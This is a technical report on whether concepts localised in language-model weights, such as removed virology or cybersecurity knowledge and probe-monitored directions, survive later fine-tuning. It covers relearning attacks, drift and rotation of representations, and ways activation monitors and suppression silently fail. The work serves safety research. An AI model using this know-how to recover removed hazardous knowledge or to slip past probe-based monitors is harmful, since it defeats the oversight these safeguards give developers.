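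The more realistic test used an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, with about 40 million tokens each from virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. To try to recover a removed field, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about half a million tokens from that field, for up to 200 passes, and kept the best result. GRAM again resisted recovery about as well as filtering did, while fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. This test used far less text for recovery than the SGTM test, which kept adding biology text until the model had caught up. Roland and colleagues expect more data to bring back part of the knowledge even in a filtered model.

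Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger models fell further behind a normal model of the same size on the removed fields and recovered less after fine-tuning. Part of this trend comes from keeping the attacker's sample at half a million tokens while the training data grew. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

### Ablating first or fine-tuning first

In all of these relearning tests, researchers train a model with routing, ablate the chosen parameters, fine-tune the model, and then measure how much knowledge returns. To test whether a placed concept stays in those parameters, they would have to fine-tune the complete model without routing before ablating them.

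Suppose a model has a virology compute ratio of 1.0 with the module on and 0.6 with it off. A developer then trains the complete model to follow instructions and switches the module off again. If the ratio is still 0.6, the knowledge stayed in the module. If it is now 0.9, much of the knowledge has moved or been copied into the core, and switching off the module no longer offers much protection. The published tests do not distinguish these outcomes. Relearning was slow, which shows that the remaining parameters held little of the removed knowledge at the moment of ablation, but ablation also removed the knowledge that fine-tuning might have spread.

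No published test appears to have used the reverse order. Roland and colleagues say they do not know how GRAM interacts with instruction tuning or RLHF, which might reinforce the separation or erode it. In a July 2026 blog post about the work, they still list instruction-tuning a GRAM model as an open problem and say nobody has applied the method to Anthropic's production models.

A developer could avoid the problem by ablating first and then doing all later training on the reduced model. The relearning tests support this order, and it would suit an open-weights release. But GRAM's main advantage is that one training run produces many versions. If each version needed its own fine-tuning and preference training, the developer would lose part of that advantage and would also have to keep the removed subject out of the later data.

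Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, study the same question at a much finer scale. Their model, NULLs, has a shared backbone of neurons plus a pool of "sink" neurons, and each source of text activates its own fixed, random selection from the pool. In one version, each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles has its own selection. In another, they trained on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, switched off the books' sinks, and then fine-tuned on some of the books' text. The model relearned at the same rate as one that had never seen the books, while fine-tuning undid an ordinary unlearning method within ten steps. Here too, the ablation came before the fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues describe how to post-train without losing the localisation as an important open question, and suggest an extra loss term to preserve it.

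Two of GRAM's settings give some indirect evidence because they resemble parts of ordinary fine-tuning. When p_as is 1, text from a special field updates the core every time, as it would if a developer fine-tuned all the parameters without routing. On the children's stories, raising p_as from 0 to 1 raised the compute ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, and the ratio after relearning from 0.78 to 0.97. Ablation was much less effective when the core had always been updated on the same text. However, these models were trained that way from the start, and a model whose knowledge is already in a module might respond differently to a short period of such updates.

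The other setting, p_cr, affects general ability. When it is 1, every batch of general text runs with a module switched on, and the core starts to rely on the modules. Performance on general stories with all modules off was 0.79 in that case, compared with about 0.93 at moderate settings. Fine-tuning a complete model with its modules on could plausibly create the same dependence. Ablating the modules would then damage general ability even if the hazardous knowledge had stayed in place.

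### Absorption

One reason to expect knowledge to stay in the chosen parameters is that, in several routing experiments, examples without a label still mostly trained those parameters. Cloud and colleagues named this effect absorption. They proposed that labelled examples first build useful features in the chosen parameters, and the model then uses those features to predict related unlabelled text. This would reduce its errors on that text, leaving little pressure to learn the same features elsewhere.

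Ghosal and colleagues give a similar account of why facts end up in the sinks. Every document updates the backbone, and these updates interfere with a fact that appears in only one source. The sinks for that source get the same signal with much less interference, so they learn the fact first. After that, training no longer pushes the backbone to store the fact, and other updates gradually overwrite any trace of it there.

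Shilov and colleagues measured the effect on a model that learned English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled, ablated the designated parameters and worked out how much Spanish a normal model would need to do equally well. In one run, the rest of the network had learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as a normal model would learn from 965,000, or about 0.7%. In their largest model (64 million parameters), this leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models.

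They also took a model trained with perfect labels, turned off all masking, and computed the gradient for individual stories relative to the size of the parameters. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the designated parameters than in the rest of the network, while English stories did the opposite.

GRAM showed the same pattern with real data. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training text, and the unlabelled batches ran through the core and all the modules, updating all of them. After ablation, the compute ratio on the removed fields was 0.60. A model trained with filtering, which treated the unlabelled hazardous text as general text, had a ratio of 0.85. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but have not investigated the mechanism directly.

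An unlabelled batch is very similar to a batch in ordinary fine-tuning, since every parameter takes part and nothing is masked. This suggests that absorption could also keep later learning in the module, though no experiment has tested this. If a model already predicts virology well with its module, fine-tuning on virology questions should put little pressure on the core to relearn the subject, and new facts might go to the module as well.

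Absorption could fail in later training for at least two reasons. In all of these experiments, the model continued to receive labelled examples alongside the unlabelled ones, which may have helped keep the knowledge in its assigned place, but later training would include no labelled examples. Absorption also seems to require the module to be active while the model makes its predictions. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption in DEMix, an older design that sends each text through only one expert module, so the module for the target subject never processed the unlabelled text. A developer who switched a module off for safety during fine-tuning would therefore lose absorption, and any virology in the fine-tuning data would go into the core.

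The gradient measurements are weaker evidence than the leakage figures. Spanish and English stories produced gradients of similar size in the parameters outside the designated set, even though ablation showed that little Spanish had been learned there. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the direction of the gradients probably matters as well as their size. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared a base Gemma 2 model from Google with its instruction-tuned version, and found that layers with larger gradients on general text had not changed more during tuning and, if anything, had changed slightly less. So we cannot predict where later training will change a network just by measuring gradients before it starts.

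Later training may also reward something other than recalling facts. For instance, fine-tuning on refusals teaches the model when to withhold an answer about viruses, and it is unclear whether the virology module or the core would learn this. Absorption into the module could even be unhelpful, because switching the module off would then remove the refusal behaviour along with most of the knowledge about viruses.

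### Ownership marks in the weights

In watermarking research, a developer writes a secret mark into a model's weights, someone else fine-tunes the model, and the developer then looks for the mark in the same place. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) stores each bit of the mark in the sign of a sum. A secret key determines which weights go into the sum and whether each is first multiplied by +1 or −1. If the weights are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4 and the multipliers are +1, −1 and +1, the sum is 0.9, and its positive sign represents a 1. Fine-tuning that moves each weight by at most 0.1 cannot bring the sum below 0.6, so the bit survives. The full method stores copies of each bit in several weight matrices and takes a vote in which sums further from zero count for more.

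Zhang and colleagues tested 32-bit marks in OPT models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They put each model through three rounds of full fine-tuning on medical, legal or mathematical text, adding a new mark after each round. They report that the earlier marks stayed readable with high accuracy throughout and decayed less than marks made with two older methods. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, half the peak Lambert gives for OLMo 2's SFT, so the weights may have moved less than in a typical fine-tuning recipe. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes several other weight watermarks as robust to fine-tuning.

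A mark of this kind is much easier to preserve than a concept. The model does not use it to make predictions, and nothing in fine-tuning specifically pushes thousands of weights in the one combination that would flip a bit, so small changes to individual weights tend to cancel out in the sum. Fine-tuning on biology, however, is likely to change the parameters that the model uses for biology. The test also measures only the weights. A set of weights could stay close to its old values but function differently because earlier layers had changed its inputs.

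Watermarks embedded in a model's representations are closer to placed concepts, and their designers plan for them to move. *SEAL* (2025) ties a mark to the hidden representations of chosen facts and includes a re-anchoring step to track those representations as they drift during fine-tuning. *SAME* (2026) aligns a private vocabulary with the model's semantic space so that the two can change together, and reports that the mark survives successive fine-tuning tasks. These marks stay readable because they can move with the model, but a monitor or an ablation tied to a fixed location works only if the concept stays there.

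## How to tell whether a concept has stayed, turned or moved

To find out what later training did to a concept, researchers run the same examples through the versions of the model from before and after that training, and compare the activations at the same layer and token position. Each of the usual measures detects some of the five fates and misses others, and a few can give a perfect score even when a safeguard has failed.

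### The angle between the old and new directions

If g_old and g_new are the differences between the two group averages before and after later training, the cosine of the angle θ between them is

cos θ = (g_old · g_new) / (‖g_old‖ ‖g_new‖)

When the sea concept turned, its difference vector went from (3, 0, 4) to (0, 3, 4). The dot product of the two vectors is 16 and both have length 5, so the cosine is 16/25 = 0.64 and the angle between them is about 50°.

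The cosine detects only turning. If the concept weakens to (0.6, 0, 0.8), the cosine is still 1, because the formula divides by the lengths. If the concept moves to another layer, g_new is mostly sampling noise and the cosine will be close to zero, which a developer could mistake for a sharp turn. The cosine's sign also matters, because after a complete reversal a monitor would flag exactly the wrong texts. *Geometric Evolution Maps* reports cosines without their sign, so a complete reversal would look the same as no turn in its results.

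Both differences also have to be in the same units. A few coordinates of the residual stream usually have very large values and can dominate the cosine. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured how far the direction for unsafe requests had turned between base models and models trained from them. For one pair of models, the cosine of the raw activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across eight runs with overlapping sets of prompts. After Tsatsos divided each coordinate in both models by its standard deviation in the base model, the cosine was steady at 0.82.

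Some researchers compare the weights of two trained probes instead of two average differences. This can make a concept seem to have turned more than it has, because many different probes may separate the same examples equally well. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, computed a probe direction and an average-difference direction for separating reasoning problems from factual questions in one unchanged model, Qwen3-0.6B. At a middle layer, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.73, although each separated the two groups almost perfectly.

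### The noise floor

Two samples of text give slightly different averages, and so slightly different directions, even if nobody has changed the model. The noise floor is the cosine that two such estimates reach with each other. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for estimates from two halves of one sample:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of examples in each group before the split, d is the number of coordinates, and ρ is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread of examples along one coordinate. More examples reduce the noise. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that the variance of such a direction falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of comparison examples. More coordinates add noise because each contributes its own error.

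Varshney measured ρ = 61.33 in a small Qwen model. With that value, 89 examples per group and 1,536 coordinates, κ is about 218 and the floor is 0.982. If ρ were 10, κ would be about 5.8 and the floor 0.59. A developer who then found a cosine of 0.59 might report that a concept had turned by 54° when it had not moved.

Measured floors differ widely. Varshney found 0.978 to 0.994 at different layers of the Qwen model. *Geometric Evolution Maps* found an average of 0.970 across seven models, but only 0.760 for Gemma 2 2B. In a speech model, *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed the direction for "angry" from each half of a group of ten speakers, and the two directions had a cosine of 0.65. The directions for "angry" and "surprise", also computed from different speakers, had a cosine of 0.60. A cosine of 0.65 between an old and a new direction might therefore indicate a large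 turn in one model but be no evidence of a turn in another.

The floor should be measured in the changed model as well as the original, because later training may make the estimate noisier. Varshney did this for quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision. In a 4-bit copy of the Qwen model, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.965 with the original. Estimates from two halves of the sample within the 4-bit model had a cosine of 0.980 with each other, with a standard deviation of only 0.005 across random splits, so Varshney concluded that the direction had really turned. The 8-bit copy had a cosine of 0.9999 with the original, which Varshney reports as no detected movement rather than proof of preservation, because the test could not detect a shortfall smaller than about 0.01.

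When both models are given the same prompts, the two estimates share many of their sampling errors, so the cosine for a direction that has not turned would fall somewhere between the floor and 1. A cosine well below the floor is therefore good evidence of a turn, but one above the floor does not rule out a small turn.

If the two estimates come from independent samples, a standard correction is available. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) states it for correlations:

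observed value = true value × √(r₁ r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two estimates. Another standard formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts the agreement r between two halves into the reliability of the full sample. The 0.65 for "angry" becomes 0.79. If the old and new estimates both had that reliability, an observed cosine of 0.60 would correspond to a true one of about 0.76, and the apparent turn would shrink from 53° to about 40°.

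Placed concepts have an advantage here because developers choose the anchor, so it has no sampling error. But training may not put a concept exactly at its anchor, so developers also need to measure the concept's direction just after placement.

A separate baseline shows whether the concept turned more than everything else did. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and measured their turns the same way. If the controls turn just as far, the turning is not specific to the concept, but it could still break a monitor or a suppression method that uses the old direction.

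### Frozen and refitted probes

A frozen probe keeps the weights w_old and the cut-off it learned on the original model, so its score for an activation h_new from the changed model is w_old · h_new. A refitted probe learns new weights and a new cut-off from the changed model. Researchers compare the two by accuracy or by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

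The refitted probe tests decodability, which means whether a simple classifier can recover the concept from the layer at all. It doesn't test stable location, because refitting searches the whole layer for a direction that works. Suppose later training rotated every activation by the same rotation Q. Rotating the old weights in the same way gives

(Qw) · (Qh) = w · h

so every example gets its old score back and the accuracy is unchanged, whether the rotation was 1° or 90°. Nabi's comparison before and after reinforcement learning shows how far the two properties can separate. Across layers, the old and new directions had an average cosine of 0.453, while a refitted probe had an AUROC of 1.00 both times.

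If the frozen probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the concept is still in the layer but the old probe no longer fits. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found this pattern after fine-tuning, and retraining the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. If both probes fail, the concept may have weakened or moved to another layer, and the next step is to refit probes at every layer.

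The size of the difference between the two probes is harder to interpret. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on code. A frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a refitted probe's fell from 0.864 to 0.792. They warn that these figures don't support attributing the refitted probe's loss to missing information and the frozen probe's additional loss to turning.

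Refitting a probe can also introduce changes of its own. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gave a model different instructions and fitted truth probes under each, using conversations with an ally, then tested them on conversations with a rival. In the most extreme case, the refitted probe and the frozen one both scored 1.000 on the ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one scored 0.986. On a different task, however, frozen directions fell to 0.282 while refitted probes reached 1.000.

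### A shift without a turn

A frozen probe can fail even when the concept has not turned or weakened. Suppose later training moves every activation by 3 against the sea direction. The average sea text now scores 3.4 instead of 6.4, and the average other text scores −1.6 instead of 1.4. The difference between the averages is still (3, 0, 4), so its cosine with the old difference is 1. But the average sea text scores below the old cut-off of 3.9. The developer only needs to lower the cut-off to 0.9.

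AUROC doesn't detect a uniform shift in scores, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves their ranking unchanged. In Varshney's tests on simulated activations, a large shift left the AUROC at 0.804, but accuracy at the old cut-off fell from 0.735 to 0.550. Resetting the cut-off recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When Varshney instead weakened the signal, the AUROC fell by up to 0.13, and a new cut-off recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy.

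To tell a shift from weakening, Varshney recommends plotting each example's new score against its old one and fitting a line. A pure shift changes the line's intercept but leaves its slope at 1, whereas weakening lowers the slope.

Shifts also occur in real fine-tuned models, and resetting the cut-off does not always repair the probe. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) kept a probe's weights and reset only its cut-off, using harmless prompts. Across fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's lowest accuracy rose from 0.500 to 0.595, which is still close to chance.

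### How far apart the two groups are

Weakening appears most clearly in the class separation,

d′ = (average score with the concept − average score without it) / spread of the scores

and in the ratio of d′ after later training to d′ before it, with a probe fitted to each model. Dividing by the spread matters. When the sea concept weakened, the distance between its averages fell from 5 to 1. If the individual texts also drew together until their spread was a fifth of its old size, the ratio is 1 and the concept is as readable as before, in smaller numbers. If their spread stayed the same, the ratio is 0.2 and much of the distinction has gone.

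If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, we can compute d′ from the AUROC as √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.95 gives a d′ of 2.33 and an AUROC of 0.90 gives 1.81, so this seemingly small drop in AUROC reduces the separation by 22%.

Tsatsos's second ratio, which measures how well a frozen probe fits a changed model, is the frozen probe's d′ divided by the d′ of a new probe trained on the changed model. If the examples in each group scatter equally in every direction and the concept has only turned by θ, this ratio should equal cos θ. After a turn of 30°, the frozen probe's d′ would be 87% of the new probe's.

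In four models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, the frozen probes kept between 88% and 98% of the separation, more than the cos θ of 0.82 to 0.86 would suggest. One possible explanation is that part of the turn was into directions along which the examples hardly vary. The angle alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a monitor still works, and testing the monitor directly is safer.

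### Movement of the whole layer

Per-example drift compares the activations of each example x before and after later training, without using any concept labels:

drift = 1 − average of cos(h_old(x), h_new(x))

Drift, which is one minus the cosine similarity between activations before and after training, shows how much a layer has changed overall but can miss a change in one concept. If an activation goes from (100, 1) to (100, −1), its drift is only 0.0002, even though any concept in the second coordinate has reversed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that activations before and after supervised fine-tuning had very high cosine similarity, but the features extracted from them by a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into many simpler parts) differed considerably.

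Drift can also be large when the layer has only rotated. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis tests for this by finding the rotation that best maps the old activations onto the new ones. Let X and Y be tables of old and new activations, with one row per example and each column's average subtracted. The method looks for the rotation Q (which may include a reflection) that minimises

‖XQ − Y‖²

The singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ gives the solution, Q = UVᵀ. A small remaining error means that one rotation explains most of the change. The developer can then rotate the old concept direction by Q and compare it with the new one. If they match, the concept turned with the rest of the layer. Otherwise, something more specific happened to the concept.

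In a layer with thousands of coordinates, the rotation has many free parameters, so the developer should check the error on examples not used in the fit. Duan fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones to repair monitors, and also tried random rotations and wrongly paired examples. Both made the monitors much worse, which suggests that the fitted map had captured a real correspondence.

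Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, track the region that a concept's examples occupy. They describe it with an axis, a spread and a norm band. To find the axis a, they rescale every activation to length one, average them and rescale the result. The spread is the largest value of 1 − cos(x, a) among the examples, and the norm band runs from the length of the shortest activation to that of the longest. After later training they fit the capsule again and record three kinds of change:

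| Capsule measure | Formula | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Axis rotation | 1 − cos(a_old, a_new) | The examples turning as a group |
| Change in spread | spread_new − spread_old | The examples scattering or drawing together in direction |
| Change in norm band | width_new − width_old, and the change in each limit | Activations becoming longer, shorter or more varied in length |

The capsule uses only examples with the concept, so its axis also contains whatever those examples share with all other text. In the sea example, the average sea text went from (4, 1, 5) to (1, 4, 5). If the axis follows this average, it turns by 38°, although the concept direction turned by 50°. For most of the image models that Tang and colleagues tested, a concept's capsule contained other images almost as often as images of the concept, so its movement is weak evidence about that concept in particular. Capsules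 for groups of related words were much more distinct. A single unusual text can also change the spread and the norm band, because both depend on the most extreme examples.

### What suppression leaves after a turn

For an activation h and an old direction u of length one, suppression gives

h′ = h − (h · u)u

If the concept has turned by θ, its new direction is cos θ · u + sin θ · v, where v is a unit vector at right angles to u. Suppression removes the u component and leaves sin θ · v, so the distance between the two group averages falls to sin θ times the original.

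| Turn | Cosine | Squared length left | Distance between averages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.966 | 7% | 26% |
| 35° | 0.819 | 33% | 57% |
| 50° (the sea example) | 0.640 | 59% | 77% |
| 63° | 0.453 | 79% | 89% |

If a concept has turned by 15°, about what Varshney measured in the 4-bit model, suppressing its original direction leaves little of the squared distance between the averages. But about a quarter of the distance itself remains, which may be enough to identify the concept. For example, if the averages were originally 10 spreads apart and the examples scatter equally in every direction, the averages are still 2.6 spreads apart after suppression, and a refitted probe would have an AUROC of about 0.97.

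At 63°, the angle given by Nabi's average cosine of 0.453, the same belief is wrong, because suppression has reduced the distance between the averages by only 11%. Nabi's figure is for an emergent direction and has no noise floor, so it does not show that a placed concept would turn this far.

After suppression, every activation scores exactly zero along the old direction, however far the concept has turned. A developer who checked with the old probe would therefore always conclude that suppression had worked, even if it had failed. A probe refitted after suppression would reveal what is left of the concept.

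Even if a monitor still detects a concept, suppressing the concept's old direction may not fully remove it. Tsatsos found that concept directions turned by 17° to 35°, while the frozen probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If a direction also turned by 35° in the unscaled activations, where suppression takes place, suppressing the old direction would leave about a third of the concept's squared length.

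### Causal tests

Applied to the sea example, these measures give the following results. The old cut-off is 3.9.

| What happened | Cosine | Distance along old direction | Distance along new direction | Average sea score | Does suppressing the old direction change the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6.4 | Yes |
| Stayed, but all activations shifted | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.4 | Yes |
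| Turned | 0.64 | 3.2 | 5 | 4.6 | Partly |
| Weakened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 | Yes, if the model still uses it |
| Moved to another layer | Not meaningful | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | No |
| Stayed, but the model stopped using it | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6.4 | No |

Only the last column distinguishes a concept that stayed from one the model no longer uses, and filling it in requires an intervention. Suppressing what is at the old location tests whether the model depends on it. Steering adds a multiple of the direction there, h′ = h + αu, and tests whether that change can influence the answers.

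Both tests need a comparison with random directions. *Geometric Evolution Maps* found that ablating a concept's direction reduced the separation between the two groups by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. This is a weak control, because a random direction in a space with thousands of coordinates hardly overlaps with any concept. The experiment measured separation inside the model but did not measure its answers.

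Ravulapalli and Chadha gave a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters a list matching names to tasks, then asked for one person's task. Steering the model towards the answer decoded by a probe corrected 174 of 271 mistakes, while random directions of the same length corrected 21. This shows that the location can influence the answer. They point out that it doesn't show that the model normally uses the same direction. They also checked answers that had been right before steering. Earlier in pretraining, steering lowered overall accuracy slightly, from 0.255 to 0.238.

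The result of a steering test also depends on the strength of the intervention. In one of Varshney's steering experiments, adding the refusal direction at strength 1 made the model refuse nearly all harmless requests, but at strength 4 the model refused none. Varshney did not measure the quality of the text, so the model may have been producing nonsense at that strength. A developer who tried only strength 4 might have concluded that the direction had no effect on refusal.

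A direction can also stay in place while its role changes, and the cosine similarity between the directions before and after training would not reveal this. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) identified features of base models that began responding to harmful instructions in the chat versions, and used causal interventions to confirm that these features now controlled refusal.

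Suppression that a developer has built into a model's weights can be tested by behaviour alone. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?* trains such models further and checks whether the intended behaviour persists.

All these tests need a baseline result from before fine-tuning or preference training. Without one, finding that suppressing a placed concept has no effect afterwards could mean that the model stopped using that location or that it never used it. This baseline is still missing for Fraser's anchored transformers.

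## Why a network can rearrange its code without changing its behaviour

The encoder and decoder of the colour autoencoder could rotate together without changing the reconstructed colours. Similarly, in other networks, the weights that write a concept into the activations can change together with the later weights that use it, so that the concept moves to a new direction while the network's outputs stay exactly the same.

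### Rotations that leave every output unchanged

The simplest network with this freedom has two layers and no nonlinearity:

y = W₂W₁x

W₁ turns the input x into a hidden activation h = W₁x, and W₂ turns h into the output y. Let R be any rotation and Rᵀ the reverse rotation. If we replace W₁ by RW₁ and W₂ by W₂Rᵀ, the two rotations cancel:

(W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁)x = W₂W₁x

Every output is the same as before, but every hidden activation has moved from h to Rh.

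Suppose x holds two numbers, the amount of sea and the amount of weather in a text, and a developer has placed "sea" on the first hidden axis. The table shows the effect of a quarter turn. Semicolons separate the rows of each matrix.

| | W₁ | W₂ | Hidden activation, sea only | Hidden activation, weather only | Output, sea only | Output, weather only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 0; 0, 1) | (2, 0; 0, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |
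| After | (0, −1; 1, 0) | (0, 2; −3, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |

The concept "sea" is now on the second axis. A monitor reading the first axis scores a pure sea text at 0 and responds to weather with the wrong sign. Setting the first hidden number to zero would remove weather from the output and leave sea unchanged.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task in such a network. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse leaves the network's output unchanged, so the hidden code can stretch and shear as well as rotate. They illustrated this with weights that perfectly solved a task about a hierarchy of items while the items' hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant. The solutions with the smallest weights are much more alike, but they still differ by a rotation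 or reflection, so even requiring the smallest weights doesn't determine a concept's direction.

### The gradient along a rotation

Because the loss depends only on the outputs, it is the same whatever the angle θ of the rotation. Its derivative with respect to θ is therefore zero, which gives

⟨∂L/∂W₁, ΩW₁⟩ − ⟨∂L/∂W₂, W₂Ω⟩ = 0

Here Ω is the matrix (0, −1; 1, 0), and ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of A and B. A tiny turn changes W₁ in proportion to ΩW₁ and W₂ in proportion to −W₂Ω, so the equation means the gradient has no component along the turn.

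We can check this on the network in the table. Suppose the loss rises by 1 for each unit increase in the first output's dependence on weather. The gradient is then 2 for the top-right entry of W₁, 1 for the top-right entry of W₂ and 0 everywhere else. A tiny turn changes those two entries in the ratio −1 to 2, so their effects on the loss cancel: 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) prove in *Neural Mechanics* that whenever a continuous change of the parameters leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient is perpendicular to that change, for any dataset and at every point in training. The loss therefore doesn't push a code to rotate, or push it back if it has rotated. The solutions are like the flat floor of a steep-sided valley.

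### Gradient noise and weight decay

Each training step uses a gradient estimated from a small batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. Every batch's loss has the same rotation symmetry, so no single batch gradient points along a rotation. But a series of steps can still add up to one, much as a driver can work a car sideways into a parking space although its wheels only roll forwards and backwards.

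Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked out the speed of this movement. Their network is linear, learns to reproduce its input, and keeps training on one example at a time after it has converged. Noise knocks the weights slightly up the side of the valley, where the next gradient has a small component along the floor. The loss corrects the movement up the side but not the movement along the floor, which accumulates as a random walk. For random inputs of n numbers, the rate of the walk is

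D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ))

where η is the learning rate and γ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. The mean squared angle after t steps is 2Dt. With n = 3 and both η and γ at 0.1, a direction typically turns by about 10° in 220,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, the same turn would take a thousand times as many steps.

In the formula for a linear network trained with plain gradient descent, this kind of drift per step is proportional to the cube of the learning rate. The peak rate that Lambert gives for OLMo 2's SFT is 30 times lower than the one for its pretraining, which would slow the drift by a factor of 27,000 per step. The formula can't predict the drift rate in a language model, but it suggests that noise around a settled solution is unlikely to cause a large rotation in a short fine-tuning run.

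A rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged (15 before and after in the table), so weight decay doesn't favour one angle over another. It does penalise most stretches. *GaugeQuant* (2026) also uses this difference to explain why only rotations remain a symmetry of standard training. In the example, the sum would fall from 15 to 10 if the hidden signal for sea grew from 1 to 1.41, its weight in W₂ shrank from 2 to 1.41, and weather changed similarly. The outputs would stay the same, but a monitor's scores for sea would rise by 41%.

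Weight decay also adds noise to the updates. Without it, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network could reproduce every example exactly, so every gradient would be zero. Weight decay prevents this exact fit, so the gradients from the penalty and the data cancel only on average, and each example still changes the weights slightly. D therefore falls to zero when γ does.

The training data also affect the rate of drift. According to a version of the formula for large n, the code for an input that makes up half of the training examples turns at less than half the rate of the codes for the others. If something similar holds in language models, a hazardous concept that developers keep out of the later training data might drift faster than a common one. In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, Pashakhanloo (2025) found that inputs the network has learned to ignore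 also turn the code for the inputs it uses. In two networks with learning rules modelled on the brain's, doubling the variance of the ignored inputs roughly quadrupled the drift, as long as that variance was small. The drift stopped when the layer had room for every dimension of the input and so ignored nothing.

Nonlinear networks drift too. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (*Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, 2024) trained a small network to predict what an agent walking down a corridor would see next, and continued training long after the loss had levelled off. The hidden units kept changing which positions they responded to, and fewer and fewer of them were active. Across 1,151 simulations with different tasks and learning rules, nearly all runs converged quickly and then moved slowly towards flatter parts of the low-loss region, where small changes to the weights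 increase the loss less. A third phase of undirected drift overlaps with this slow movement and continues indefinitely.

In most of these simulations, the researchers added noise to the weight updates. Without noise, plain gradient descent changed nothing after convergence. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* tested several kinds of noise in image networks and found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, also causes drift.

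### Adaptive optimisers

Ratzon and colleagues found that networks trained with the optimisers Adam and RMSprop drifted without the added noise that drift otherwise required. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of that parameter's gradient size. In the worked example, the two gradient entries were 2 and 1. Adam's first step scales both to 1, so the sum along the turn is 1 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 1 instead of 0. Adam therefore turns the code even though the gradient has no component in that direction.

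Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this in transformers. An attention head compares tokens through the product of two weight matrices, called query and key, and rotating both matrices together leaves that product unchanged. Singh trained pairs of models that started as the same function and differed only by such a rotation. With gradient descent, the two models kept computing the same function, apart from differences small enough to come from rounding. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56%, so they no longer computed the same attention scores.

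Singh's experiment shows that Adam's path depends on the coordinate axes, but it doesn't measure how far any concept turned. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, compares movement along the symmetries more directly. In a small transformer, a modified Adam that respects the symmetries kept this movement orders of magnitude smaller than standard Adam did. Unlike Adam, the newer optimiser Muon respects rotations, so a concept might move differently if developers switch optimisers between training stages.

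### A detour through another task

The theory of noise-driven drift assumes that the data stay the same, but later training usually changes them. Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, distinguish two ways a new task can affect the code for an old one. The new learning may use only dimensions that the old task does not, so the old code can stay where it is. Or it may interfere with the old task, and further practice then restores performance but not necessarily the code.

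The two-layer network shows why retraining may not restore the old code. Suppose training on a new task rotates W₁ by 30° and spoils the network's answers about the sea. Further training on sea texts can repair those answers by rotating W₁ back or by rotating W₂ to match, and both repairs give the same loss.

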